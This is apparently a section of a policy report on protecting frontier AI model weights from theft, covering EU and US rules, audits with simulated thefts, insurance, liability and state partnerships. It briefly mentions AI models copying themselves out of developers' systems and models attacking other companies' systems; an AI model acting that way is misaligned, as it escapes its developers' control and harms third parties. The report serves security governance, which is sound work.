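Nevo proposes small pilot sites that would run finished models but not train new ones, which makes them cheaper and quicker to build than a full data centre. A developer could move a model there if tests after training showed that it was unexpectedly dangerous or valuable. The pilots would also let friendly agencies test a real SL5 system by attacking it, and would produce the first measurements of how much the security rules slow people down.

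## Which laws, contracts and audits could make protection enforceable

A developer can promise any of the measures in the SL5 standard and then put them off. Its promise becomes an enforceable duty only if somebody else can show that it broke the promise and make it pay a price. That takes five things:

- a defined level of protection, such as the class of attacker the developer has to keep out
- a trigger that fixes when the duty begins for a given model
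- evidence that the developer has to keep or hand over
- an assessor with enough access to check the evidence
- a consequence for falling short

The European Union's rules come closest to meeting all five, but they let each developer decide which attackers to plan for beyond criminals and insiders. American rules are weaker on the level of protection, on who assesses it, or on both.

### Fines for weak security and fines for theft

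The earlier worked example shows why the assessor matters as much as the size of the fine. A rule requiring the developer to spend $409 million, the best amount for society, instead of the $179 million it chose would leave it $140 million worse off. The additional $230 million would prevent only $90 million of the developer's own expected loss.

Suppose a regulator can fine the developer 3% of its annual revenue, which is $1.08 billion at revenue of $3 billion a month. If the fine is for weak security, the developer is better off complying when its chance of being caught is above 13% (140 ÷ 1,080). A fine only for an actual theft would have much less effect. Even if every theft led to the full fine, the developer's loss from a theft would rise from $2 billion to $3.08 billion, and it would raise its security spending only to $222 million.

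So a fine can achieve far more if an assessor checks compliance before a theft than if the fine only follows the theft. But the assessor must be able to tell $409 million of protection from $179 million, which is impossible without access to the developer's systems.

### The European Union's security duty

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, as it does for frontier models. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, providers of these models must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Recital 115* adds that this protection should take account of "model theft" and could include securing model weights. Recitals guide how courts and officials read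 a law but do not themselves create duties.

The word "adequate" does not specify which attackers a developer should plan for. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) supplies most of that detail. Developers can sign the Code voluntarily and use it to demonstrate that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025, while Meta refused. A company that does not sign has the same legal duty but must demonstrate compliance in another way.

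Under the Code, each signatory sets a "Security Goal" naming the attackers it intends to stop. The goal has to include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could argue that the last phrase covers states, because a frontier developer should expect foreign intelligence services to target it. But a developer could answer that the limit to "non-state" external threats was deliberate. A draft from March 2025 set RAND's SL3 as the minimum, while the final version cites RAND's report only as an example of relevant guidance.

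The Code's wording on insiders is less ambiguous and may cause trouble for Anthropic. It does not limit insider threats to unsophisticated ones, whereas Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic could argue that it still protects against other insiders, and the AI Office would have to decide whether that is enough.

An appendix lists measures for signatories to take, including keeping a register of every device and location that stores a model's weights, encrypting the weights, restricting access to them, and setting off an alert if anyone copies them to an unmanaged device. Signatories also check the backgrounds of employees and contractors who might gain access. Most of these measures belong to RAND's SL2 or SL3. The appendix also includes confidential computing, an SL4 measure, but only "as appropriate".

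The Code (Samwald et al.) also exempts any model less capable than at least one model anyone can download. This makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing such a model. If open models are about four months behind the frontier, the duty to protect a model may last only a few months after its release. The exemption is harder to apply to a model that is less capable than an open one overall but better at cyberattacks, because the Code does not specify how to compare models with different strengths.

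A larger gap is that the Act's rules are least certain for models a company never sells, which are the ones a state would most want to steal. The Act applies to models placed on the European market. Another of its recitals excludes models used purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. A company could argue that this describes an internal model like Anthropic's Model 2. The AI Office could reply that work on future products is essential to those products.

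#### What the Commission can see and do

Before releasing a model, a signatory must send the AI Office a report that states its Security Goal, describes all its security measures and explains how they meet the goal. It can remove passages only if national security law requires their removal. For its most capable models, it normally updates the report at least every six months. If it discovers a serious breach, including the exfiltration of weights, it must make a first report within five days. The AI Office should therefore see much more than the public does, though most of that information comes from the developer.

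The Code calls for independent security reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and the developer makes that judgment. A company with a strong security team can therefore assess its own work. The Code is stricter about tests of what a model can do, which normally require an independent outside evaluator.

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to investigate and enforce. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) reports that the office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use formal powers if those fail. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it used these powers on 29 August to send legally binding requests for information, some of them about how developers safeguard their models against physical, human and AI-related risks. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate a model itself. The EU's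 digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed in Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that received requests.

The requests followed incidents in which AI models attacked other companies, so officials may focus more on what models do than on who could steal them. The two subjects overlap, since the Code treats a model that copies itself out of a developer's systems as a kind of insider threat.

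A company with inadequate safeguards faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In extreme cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). A fine suits weak weight security better than a recall, because withdrawing a model would hurt the developer but would also cut off European customers and could not bring back a stolen copy.

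Staffing is probably the tightest limit on the AI Office's enforcement. Agence Europe reported earlier in 2026 that 40 of the office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. Fortune (2026) says the EU was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, that investigators may interview company staff, and that a new tool lets whistleblowers contact the office. Whistleblowers could be especially useful for weight security, because an engineer knows whether colleagues still keep weights on laptops, and this may not appear in documents from headquarters.

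Attackers can also target regulators. In May 2026, when the Commission still depended on companies to offer access voluntarily, journalists asked how it would keep unauthorized people from gaining that access. A spokesman promised necessary precautions but gave no details, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission is now building its own secure test environments. But officials do not need a copy of a developer's weights to check how well it guards them, because they can inspect its systems on its premises.

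### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks from models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by "internal or external parties".

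These words are broad enough to include spies and insiders. But the law requires the developer to describe its practices without setting a standard for them, so a company could comply by truthfully describing weak security. If it promised strong security and failed to provide it, the state's attorney general could seek up to $1 million per violation. In the worked example, penalties would make the more expensive protection worthwhile only if there were at least 140 violations. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

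The law's reporting rule also does not cover the most likely kind of state theft. A developer must report the exfiltration of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a spy agency copied a model and used it quietly, the developer would not have to report it. The EU's five-day rule does not require death or injury.

California enforces companies' own frameworks, so the law can be only as demanding as those frameworks. Stelling and colleagues use the term "containment" for controls that stop a model from being stolen or copying itself out. Their median score of 21% for risk treatment combines containment with safeguards against misuse and evidence that a model is safe.

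Their ideal framework has the first two elements of an enforceable duty: a measurable sign of danger and a measurable level of protection. If a model shows that sign, the company has to reach that level of protection or pause. Few frameworks come close. Most are vague about how much risk the company will accept, and several measure risk against what competitors do, which could let standards fall across the industry. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, meaning that when the frameworks came out, they had not committed to having their own auditors check that they kept their commitments.

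As amended, New York's RAISE Act resembles California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, against 15 days in California, and raises the maximum fine to $3 million for repeat violations. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. That office could build the expertise to question a developer's framework, but the fines are still tiny compared with a frontier developer's revenue.

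Illinois's SB 315 requires safety audits by an outside assessor from 2028, which California does not. How much the audits improve weight security will depend on the standard the auditors apply. An auditor who only checks whether a company follows its own framework can identify violations but has no basis for objecting if the framework itself is weak. The audits will also start too late to cover the models that developers train in 2027.

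### Federal promises, purchases and export rules

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company agrees to monitor its models, have an internal team check its internal controls, work with an independent auditor, and make a board committee responsible for ensuring that problems are fixed.

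The Accord's commitments, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, concern what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". They do not mention weights or theft. Controls that keep a model from escaping may also slow a thief, but a company could keep every promise in the Accord and still let an employee take the weights.

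Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord also doesn't set up a common auditor or a single testing method. The companies plan to meet regularly to agree on standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and that plaintiffs have already sued over developers' alleged coordination to slow AI development. It also notes that Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would include independent evaluation and many of the Accord's other principles.

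The Accord has some legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive customers, and it has brought cases over false claims about data security. A developer that announced independent audits and never held them would take some legal risk. The risk comes from the false statement, so a company can avoid it by promising less.

#### Security as a condition of sale

The federal government can also refuse to buy from developers with weak security. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for 2026 (section 1627 in the Senate's version of the bill) directs the Defense Department to write a framework of cybersecurity and physical security requirements for the AI it acquires, covering theft, insider threats and supply chain risks. The section includes model weights in its definition of what contractors have to protect.

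This is the most promising American provision for protecting weights against states. The department knows more than any other buyer about how foreign intelligence services work, and it can send its own assessors and end a contract. But Congress let the department decide how strict the requirements should be, and they bind only companies that want to sell to it.

The department's business may be too small to persuade developers to pay for more protection. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A developer that kept half of the maximum as profit would earn $100 million, but the additional protection costs it $140 million in the worked example. A contract condition would give developers a stronger incentive if other agencies and allied governments adopted it too, or if private customers treated meeting it as a sign of quality.

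#### Controls on exporting weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have restricted exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, closed model weights. A company would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for some allied countries. Open weights were exempt. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it.

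Even if the rule had been in force, it would mainly have governed where developers chose to send their weights and would have done little directly to stop spies from stealing them. It could have helped indirectly by keeping copies out of poorly guarded foreign data centres, and the department could have made good security a condition of an export licence.

Although Executive Order 14409 set up voluntary testing of frontier models in June 2026, the US government used export powers against a developer that same month. It directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after concerns that users could get round their safeguards. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it cut off all users on 12 June. More than 100 approved American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 two weeks later, and the government lifted its restrictions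 on 30 June, except for some on foreign users of Mythos, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026).

The episode was about customer access, not theft, but it shows that the government can impose a severe consequence within days. It also shows what happens when the other elements are missing. Anthropic had no published standard to meet beforehand, and customers with no part in the problem also lost the models.

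### The public arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Defined level | Trigger | Evidence | Assessor with access | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Partly: must cover criminals and insiders; states unclear | Yes: training computation, for models on the EU market | Yes: report to the AI Office | Partly: the AI Office, with few staff; outside review often optional | Yes: up to 3% of turnover, or withdrawal |
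| State laws | No: developers set their own in California | Yes: training computation and company size in California | Partly: published framework | Partly: outside audits in Illinois from 2028 | Weak: up to $1 million per violation in California |
| White House Accord | No | Vague: training or deploying frontier models | Reports to a board committee | Partly: an auditor the company chooses | None in the Accord itself |
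| Defence purchases (section 1513) | Left to the Defense Department | Yes: selling AI to the department | Left to the department and its contracts | Possible: the department | Yes: loss of business |
| January 2025 export rule | No general level | Yes: exporting closed weights above 10²⁶ operations | Licence application | Commerce Department | Unenforced since May 2025 |

Nothing in the EU's texts, California's law or the Accord expressly requires a developer to keep its weights from a foreign state. The Defense Department could impose that requirement on its suppliers, and the AI Office could try to interpret the Code as including it, but no developer can yet meet it. A regulator could reasonably demand SL3 now and a plan with dates for reaching SL4, but a fine for failing to reach SL5 in 2027 would punish a company for missing a standard it had no means of meeting.

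### How an audit could test security without helping attackers

An auditor can begin with documents and settings, for example by checking whether the list of people with access to the weights matches the company's records. The next step is to sample what people actually did. If 5% of accesses to the weights lacked the required second approval, a random sample of 60 accesses would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The sample can only cover accesses that the company logged, so the auditor also has to look for ways a thief could avoid the logs, such as by working on an unmonitored computing cluster like Anthropic's.

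The most informative test is a simulated theft. To avoid putting real weights at risk, the company could place a two-terabyte file of random numbers in the same storage, and a test team with an ordinary researcher's privileges could try to get it out. The auditor would record how much data left, which controls stopped it and how long the company took to notice.

A failed test attack shows only that the team could not find a way in with the time and money it had. By RAND's budget figures, simulating an OC3 attacker could cost up to $1 million and an OC4 attacker up to $10 million. Nobody can hire a team equal to an OC5 attacker, so at SL5 an auditor would have to test parts of the system separately and rely on judgment about the whole.

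The company and its regulator would receive the full findings. The public could get a short statement giving the date, the systems examined, the class of attacker simulated, whether the company met the required level, and how many serious weaknesses it still had to fix. This resembles ordinary practice in cloud computing, where customers who sign a confidentiality agreement see a detailed security report and everyone else sees a summary.

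Even a published summary could help an attacker choose the weakest developer. A regulator could reduce this risk by giving the developer a fixed period, such as 90 days, to repair a weakness before publication. Publishing an overall security level probably adds little risk, since the press has already reported rough levels for OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Who audits, and who pays the auditor

A good auditor needs expertise in both AI infrastructure and intelligence work, and few people have both. A large accounting firm can check whether employees complete their security training but may not know how someone could hide weights in a model's ordinary output. Intelligence agencies know the most about state attackers, but a developer may not want its government inspecting its systems, and foreign customers may object.

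The Code sets qualifications, such as a PhD or three years of relevant experience, for people who test what a model can do, but none for those who review security. In autumn 2026 California enacted a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. That process could keep out unqualified firms, but qualified ones can still have a reason to please the company they examine.

The developer usually chooses and pays its auditor. A firm that reports too many problems may lose the contract, and one that also sells security advice may end up judging its own work. Gekker and colleagues ranked audit protocols seventh in importance. Irregular, one firm that could carry out such audits, already earns money from frontier developers. This does not suggest that Irregular's work is biased, but it shows that a regulator could call on few specialists who do not already depend on developers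 for income.

Evidence from pollution control suggests that how auditors are paid matters a great deal. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, while independent measurements found that 59% did. The researchers then assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked part of their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

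A regulator could copy most of the Gujarat audit system. Developers would pay into a fund, the regulator would pick the auditor, and a second team would repeat some of the tests. A rule could also bar auditors from selling a developer other services for two years before and after an audit. Assigning auditors at random would be harder than in Gujarat, because there are few qualified firms and a meter reading is easier to recheck than a judgment about security. The Accord has none of these protections.

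Auditors also create a new route to the weights. They learn where a developer's security is weak, and a state might find an auditor easier to recruit than an employee. Auditors should pass the same background checks as employees with similar access, work on the developer's machines and leave their notes there.

### Contracts, insurance and liability

**Contracts.** Large customers already ask suppliers for independent reports on how they protect customer data. A bank could add a clause requiring its AI supplier to reach SL3, prove it with an audit and pay compensation if it fell short. The bank could probably end the contract over a failed audit, but it would struggle to claim much after a theft of the weights, because its own loss might be small and hard to prove.

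Developers could also use contracts to claim compensation from cloud companies and contractors with access to their systems. They have good reason to, as their own losses are larger. However, suppliers commonly cap their liability at a multiple of their fees, which would cover little of a $2 billion loss. Frontier developers rarely publish these contracts, and no public example sets compensation for stolen weights.

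An insurer could demand an audit and offer a lower premium for better security. In the worked example, a 5% chance of losing $2 billion would make the premium about $100 million before the insurer's costs and profit. The developer would have less reason to spend on security if the insurer could not tell how good it was. With an insurer that could judge this perfectly, the developer would spend $179 million, the same as without insurance, because the policy covers only its own loss. Insurance raises spending towards the best amount for society only if the developer is also liable for harm to others and buys cover for that harm.

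Insurers would also need to estimate the chance and cost of a theft, but they have no confirmed case to learn from. Cover for state-backed theft is also uncertain. Since 2023 the insurance market Lloyd's of London has required standalone cyber policies to exclude losses from war and from state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Quietly copying one company's weights might not meet that description, but an insurer and a developer could spend years arguing about it. No insurer is publicly known to sell cover designed for the theft of frontier weights.

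**Liability.** If courts made the developer pay for all the harm that followed a theft, its loss in the example would rise from $2 billion to $20 billion, and it would choose to spend $409 million on protection without a regulator requiring it. If victims recovered only a tenth of the $18 billion that falls on others, the developer would spend $243 million, which closes just over a quarter of the spending gap.

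Victims would probably recover little under ordinary negligence law. A hospital attacked by criminals would have to show that the criminals used the stolen model, that an open model would not have served them as well, and that the developer had been careless. Victims of a spy agency's secret operations would often be unable to show that the stolen model was used at all. A legislature could make developers liable without proof of carelessness, but this would not help a victim who cannot tell which model the attacker used. It would also give developers another reason to keep quiet about a theft, so liability works better alongside a duty to report thefts.

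Trade secret law already gives developers a modest incentive to protect their weights. In the United States, a company can sue over a stolen trade secret only if it took "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. A developer that left its weights on laptops might struggle to win a case against a rival that copied them. But courts do not expect a company to be secure against a foreign state, and the law protects the developer's property rather than the public.

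### Whether rules would reward paperwork

Some security specialists object that audits and standards teach companies to pass inspections. For example, in September 2013 an assessor certified that the American retailer Target met the payment card industry's security standard, and a few weeks later intruders began stealing the details of about 40 million cards. A company with a limited security budget may also neglect dangers that the rules leave out. Holden Karnofsky has said that work on the ASL-3 standard at Anthropic drew effort away from many smaller improvements.

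Rules can also become outdated. The Code names particular technologies, including a network login standard and 256-bit encryption, that developers may one day want to replace. But signatories can depart from most of the listed measures if they explain how an alternative achieves the same objective. This lets them adopt better methods, but also lets them make excuses for weaker ones, so the AI Office will need technical staff who can tell the difference.

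The objection is strongest when a regulator only reviews paperwork. It is much weaker if the regulator also orders simulated thefts, because a company with a well-written policy still fails if the testers get the weights out. The company might prepare for the test it expects, so the auditor should vary the method and not warn the staff who watch for intruders.

Simple checks are also useful while companies still miss basic steps, such as keeping weights off researchers' laptops. The Code requires a register of every copy, and checking it would expose that lapse within hours, without the need to simulate an attack by a state.

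## What governments can add, and what they want in return

A regulator can reasonably require a developer to protect its weights from criminals. It is harder to require a developer to defeat a foreign intelligence service, because the state controls some of the means. A company cannot tap a spy's phone or read the secret reports that show which of its employees the spy is trying to recruit.

But a government that helps guard frontier models also wants to use them and to influence who else does. Its help therefore comes with demands that a developer, its staff and its foreign customers may not want to accept.

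### What only a state can supply

**Threat intelligence.** Intelligence agencies sometimes know which companies a foreign service is targeting and which software flaws it is using. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official, told the Financial Times that developers would benefit from classified threat assessments, according to Free Press Journal. A developer that learned of a flaw in its network equipment could replace the equipment before an attack. But the agency has to protect its sources, so it can give the details only to people it has vetted and must give everyone else a less detailed version.

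Participants in the workshop behind *AI Security Priorities* ranked information and incident sharing second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. The paper does not identify this recommendation or deterrence as good for Irregular's business.

**Counterintelligence.** An agency can identify foreign officers, watch whom they approach and sometimes turn their recruits against them. A company can dismiss an employee it suspects, but it has few ways to find out who paid him. The FBI could arrest the OpenAI employee accused of hiding a recorder, and prosecutors can offer a suspect a lighter sentence for naming his contacts.

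A government investigation for a security clearance covers a person's finances, foreign contacts, travel, drug use, mental health treatment and social media, and may include a polygraph test. Lying to the investigators can be a crime. The private vetting in the SL5 standard is modeled on this process but lacks the government's powers. Gekker and colleagues suggest that the government could either extend full clearances to AI researchers in sensitive jobs or run selected checks, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence, without issuing a clearance.

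No private firm can imitate an OC5 attacker, but the government agencies that carry out attacks at that level could test a developer's defences with their own tools. If an agency broke in through a flaw that nobody else knew about, telling the developer would help to close the flaw everywhere, and the agency would lose a tool it uses against foreign targets. It might therefore prefer to report that the defences failed without explaining how.

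**Protected sites.** The Department of Energy's national laboratories already guard nuclear material and weapons secrets. Gekker and colleagues see them as a natural place to start, and argue that private companies cannot on their own achieve the physical isolation SL5 requires. That claim seems too strong for the buildings themselves, since the SL5 standard describes secure rooms that a company could pay for. But a company can't give its site the legal status of a weapons laboratory or station federal officers there.

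### How public money would change a developer's choice

Gekker and colleagues propose partnerships in which the government could share secure facilities with developers, pay for long-term security research, subsidise protection directly or through the tax system, or promise to buy from companies that reach a verified security level. Similar American partnerships in other fields often run for more than twenty years. In most of them, the government was developing the technology itself and could set security requirements from the start, which it cannot do with models that private companies have already built.

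In the earlier worked example, the developer, left alone, spends $179 million on protection. Raising that to $409 million, the best level for society, would leave it $140 million worse off.

If the government pays a share g of every security dollar, the developer's best spending becomes k·ln(p0·L/((1−g)·k)). A 50% subsidy raises it to $248 million. Raising it to $409 million takes a 90% subsidy, because the developer bears only a tenth of the total loss.

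Suppose the government instead commits to buy $300 million of AI services if an outside assessor confirms the higher level of protection. If half the revenue is profit, the developer gains $150 million, $10 million more than it needs.

| Arrangement | Total security spending | Government pays | Risk of theft left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | $179 million | Nothing | 5% |
| Half of every security dollar | $248 million | $124 million | 2.5% |
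| 90% of every security dollar | $409 million | $368 million | 0.5% |
| Conditional purchase | $409 million | $300 million, for services it can use | 0.5% |

Subsidies are expensive partly because they also cover security spending the developer would have chosen anyway. A government purchase pays the developer only if it meets the full security requirement. Like a fine for weak security, the purchase therefore depends on an assessor who can judge the developer's security accurately.

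The condition also works only if the buyer is willing to go without the model. If the developer with the best model fails its assessment, an agency that badly wants that model may waive the condition, and a developer that expects a waiver will not spend the money needed to pass.

If every dollar of protection also costs the developer a dollar in slower research, the extra profit it needs to reach the same level of protection rises to more than $400 million, or over $800 million in purchases. Either amount would still be less than the $1.7 billion of expected loss that the protection would spare everyone else.

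### What exists so far

The closest thing to a national programme is one clause in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June. The clause directed the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the head of the NSA to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" within 120 days, by 3 October. The partnerships may include threat intelligence, joint attack exercises, help with vetting staff, and better security for data centres. They may also include research that companies "cannot undertake alone" and technical support like that given to defence contractors.

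This covers nearly everything that only a state can supply. However, the clause allows these forms of help without promising any of them, sets no target security level, and depends on Congress for funding. It is unclear whether any company had joined by December, when experts who spoke to the Financial Times were still calling for closer cooperation.

Other existing arrangements have different purposes. Five developers have agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, test new models' abilities and risks, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed. The Energy Department's early partnerships with developers are for scientific research, though Gekker and colleagues think the secure facilities that support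 them could one day be used for frontier development.

Companies exchange some security information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but not all of them take part. Gekker and colleagues would prefer a dedicated centre like those in banking and energy, where members report attacks in confidence and the government passes on warnings.

The Defense Department's planned security framework could become a purchase commitment. The department's existing contracts are too small to close the gap in the worked example.

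### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

Three days before the memorandum, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. An early draft would reportedly have made government review of new models mandatory, and a later one gave agencies 90 days with each model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The final order makes review voluntary and gives agencies up to 30 days with each model.

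The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets out the process. Agencies use a classified benchmark to measure a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The NSA director then decides whether the model is powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model". If it is, a participating developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and works with officials to choose those partners. The order expressly rules out a compulsory licence.

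Agencies use this time to study what the model can do, and the order does not require them to check how well the developer guards it. The order also leaves open what "access" means. Sending requests to a model on the developer's servers adds little risk of theft, but giving an agency its own copy of the weights creates a second target for spies. The government has to protect what it receives, including from its own insiders. Even so, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about many models could attract attackers. It adds that the review could miss dangerous models if major developers stay out, officials define the covered models narrowly, or 30 days is too short.

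Outsiders cannot tell how officials have resolved these points. Officials completed the framework in August but had not published it by September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October Conner was still asking which models it covered and who was allowed to read it. His article's title calls the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system".

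Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) concludes that the order appears intended to use voluntary participation to get a result similar to mandatory approval. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic had to cut off all users of its two newest models to comply with a government directive about foreign nationals. After that, a developer may volunteer for the review to avoid harsher government action.

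The word "licensing" overstates the government's legal power, since a developer can decline the review without breaking the law. But the arrangement is harder on companies than a licence in one respect, because licence applicants can usually read the criteria and appeal against a refusal, while here the threshold is classified and the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners.

OpenAI responded to the order by proposing further measures, including mandatory CAISI tests for the most powerful models, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. The Decoder points out that such tests would favour large, well-funded companies and could shut cheaper Chinese models out of the American market.

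### Where the interests part

**Early access and control.** A month's wait can be expensive in a fast-moving industry. In the earlier example of a four-month lead worth $1 billion, a developer that could not sell its model for the first month would lose $438 million. The loss would be smaller if the developer used that month for its own safety tests or had planned to give the model only to selected partners at first.

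The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wants access to "all" AI models, but did not say which companies were taking part in the voluntary programme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The NSA both defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones, and a model that finds unknown software flaws is useful for both. The agency may therefore not want the developer to weaken that ability or help foreign companies fix every flaw.

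The sharpest conflict is over who can switch a model off. Under the June memorandum, agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. With limited exceptions, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The government's understandable concern is that soldiers could die if a supplier withdrew a system during an operation. But developers use the same power to suspend a misused model or correct a dangerous one.

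The surest way to meet the government's demand is to put a copy of the weights on government machines, but every copy adds a place from which they can be stolen. If five sites each have a 5% chance of losing the weights, and the chances are independent, there is a 23% chance that at least one of them does. Classified networks may be better guarded than a developer's data centre, but the memorandum also calls for agencies to exchange models and for national security staff to get broad access to the best ones "without delay". Both aims are hard to reconcile with SL5, which requires limiting the number of copies and the number of people with access.

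The government also has ways to punish a developer that refuses. In early 2026 the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued to overturn the label. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that the government's role in choosing trusted partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration.

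**Clearances and foreign staff.** The United States normally grants security clearances only to its own citizens, so requiring clearances would exclude many frontier researchers. Fewer would be excluded if only people who handle the weights needed one. A developer with 20 custodians could fill those posts with citizens, have a few more cleared staff to receive intelligence briefings, and let everyone else query the model. If the government also wanted to protect research ideas, the requirement would exclude far more people, because nearly every researcher would need a clearance.

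Clearances also give officials power over individual employees. In April 2025 Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA who had contradicted his claims about the 2020 election. He also suspended the clearances of people at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked. If all of a developer's custodians need clearances, the White House could disqualify them in the same way during a dispute with the developer. This risk would be smaller if background checks only produced advice and the company made the decision, but the government would have less assurance.

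**National restrictions and allies.** American developers sell to foreign governments as well as their own. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month on the company's models. OpenAI has also given its cyber models to the EU's cybersecurity agency and to national agencies in France, Germany and Poland. Polish researchers used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in widely used router software, which the manufacturer then fixed. The fixes also benefit American networks that use the same routers.

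Even at $25 per million tokens, the price assumed earlier, NATO's use would earn OpenAI at most $7.5 million a month. If Washington stopped the sales, the lost revenue would barely affect OpenAI, but the company could lose the trust of much larger customers in the same countries.

The June restrictions on foreign nationals showed allies that their access can end within days. An ally could respond by asking for a copy of the weights in its own data centre, much as the American military wants systems that no supplier can disable. It could also switch to an open-weight model, possibly a Chinese one. Strict national control can therefore lead to more copies to guard or fewer allied customers. A treaty that guaranteed access to models on American servers might avoid both, but only the government can negotiate one.

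### What rival states have in common

The United States and China could each gain from stealing the other's model weights. But Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that both governments worry about AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure and about biological weapons. A criminal or terrorist group with a powerful model could attack either country.

A state that steals a model adds to that danger by creating a second copy that somebody else could steal. Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of losing the weights to criminals. With two holders, the chance of at least one leak rises by 4.75 percentage points, to 9.75%. If a leak would cost the state $20 billion, the added risk has an expected cost of $950 million, well below the $2.6 billion that the state gained from the theft in the earlier example. A leak would have to cost the state about $55 billion before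 the added risk outweighed the gain.

So the shared fear probably wouldn't stop either state from stealing weights, except those of a model that could help cause a catastrophe. But it does give both states a reason to guard any weights they hold and to want the other to do the same. China could even prefer American weights that only China can steal to weights that anyone can steal.

Some evidence also suggests that the two governments do not share a strong fear. Chinese companies publish weights that anyone can download, including those of a Zhipu model that an American developer judged comparable to Mythos Preview at building cyber exploits. The Chinese government could have stopped that release if it had been deeply worried about such models spreading. Washington has not shown much more concern, since it excluded open-weight models from its voluntary tests. Either government might become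 more cautious if a future model made it much easier to build a biological weapon.

#### Why an agreement would need secure weights

Suppose the two countries agreed that neither would use AI to design pathogens. They could put monitoring equipment in declared data centres to record which models run there and for what purpose. Confidential computing could help if chips attested to both the weights and the software they were running. An inspector could then confirm that a model was a declared one without receiving a copy.

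The monitoring would cover only the declared machines. A two-terabyte model fits in the memory of two modern servers with eight AI chips each, which a state could keep in an ordinary office building. If someone had copied the weights to those servers, even accurate records from the declared data centres would miss the forbidden use.

Nuclear inspectors have an easier task in one respect, because they can check for missing plutonium by comparing a plant's stock with its records. A theft of weights leaves the original file in place, so inspectors would have to rely on logs of every copy and transfer. Developers need the same logs to detect a thief.

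Rules on training are easier to check, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips for weeks or months. Yonadav Shavit proposed one method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a record of the weights they were training, and inspectors would examine a sample of chips to check that the records matched the training the developer had declared. The method depends on training using many chips, so it would not find a stolen model running on two servers.

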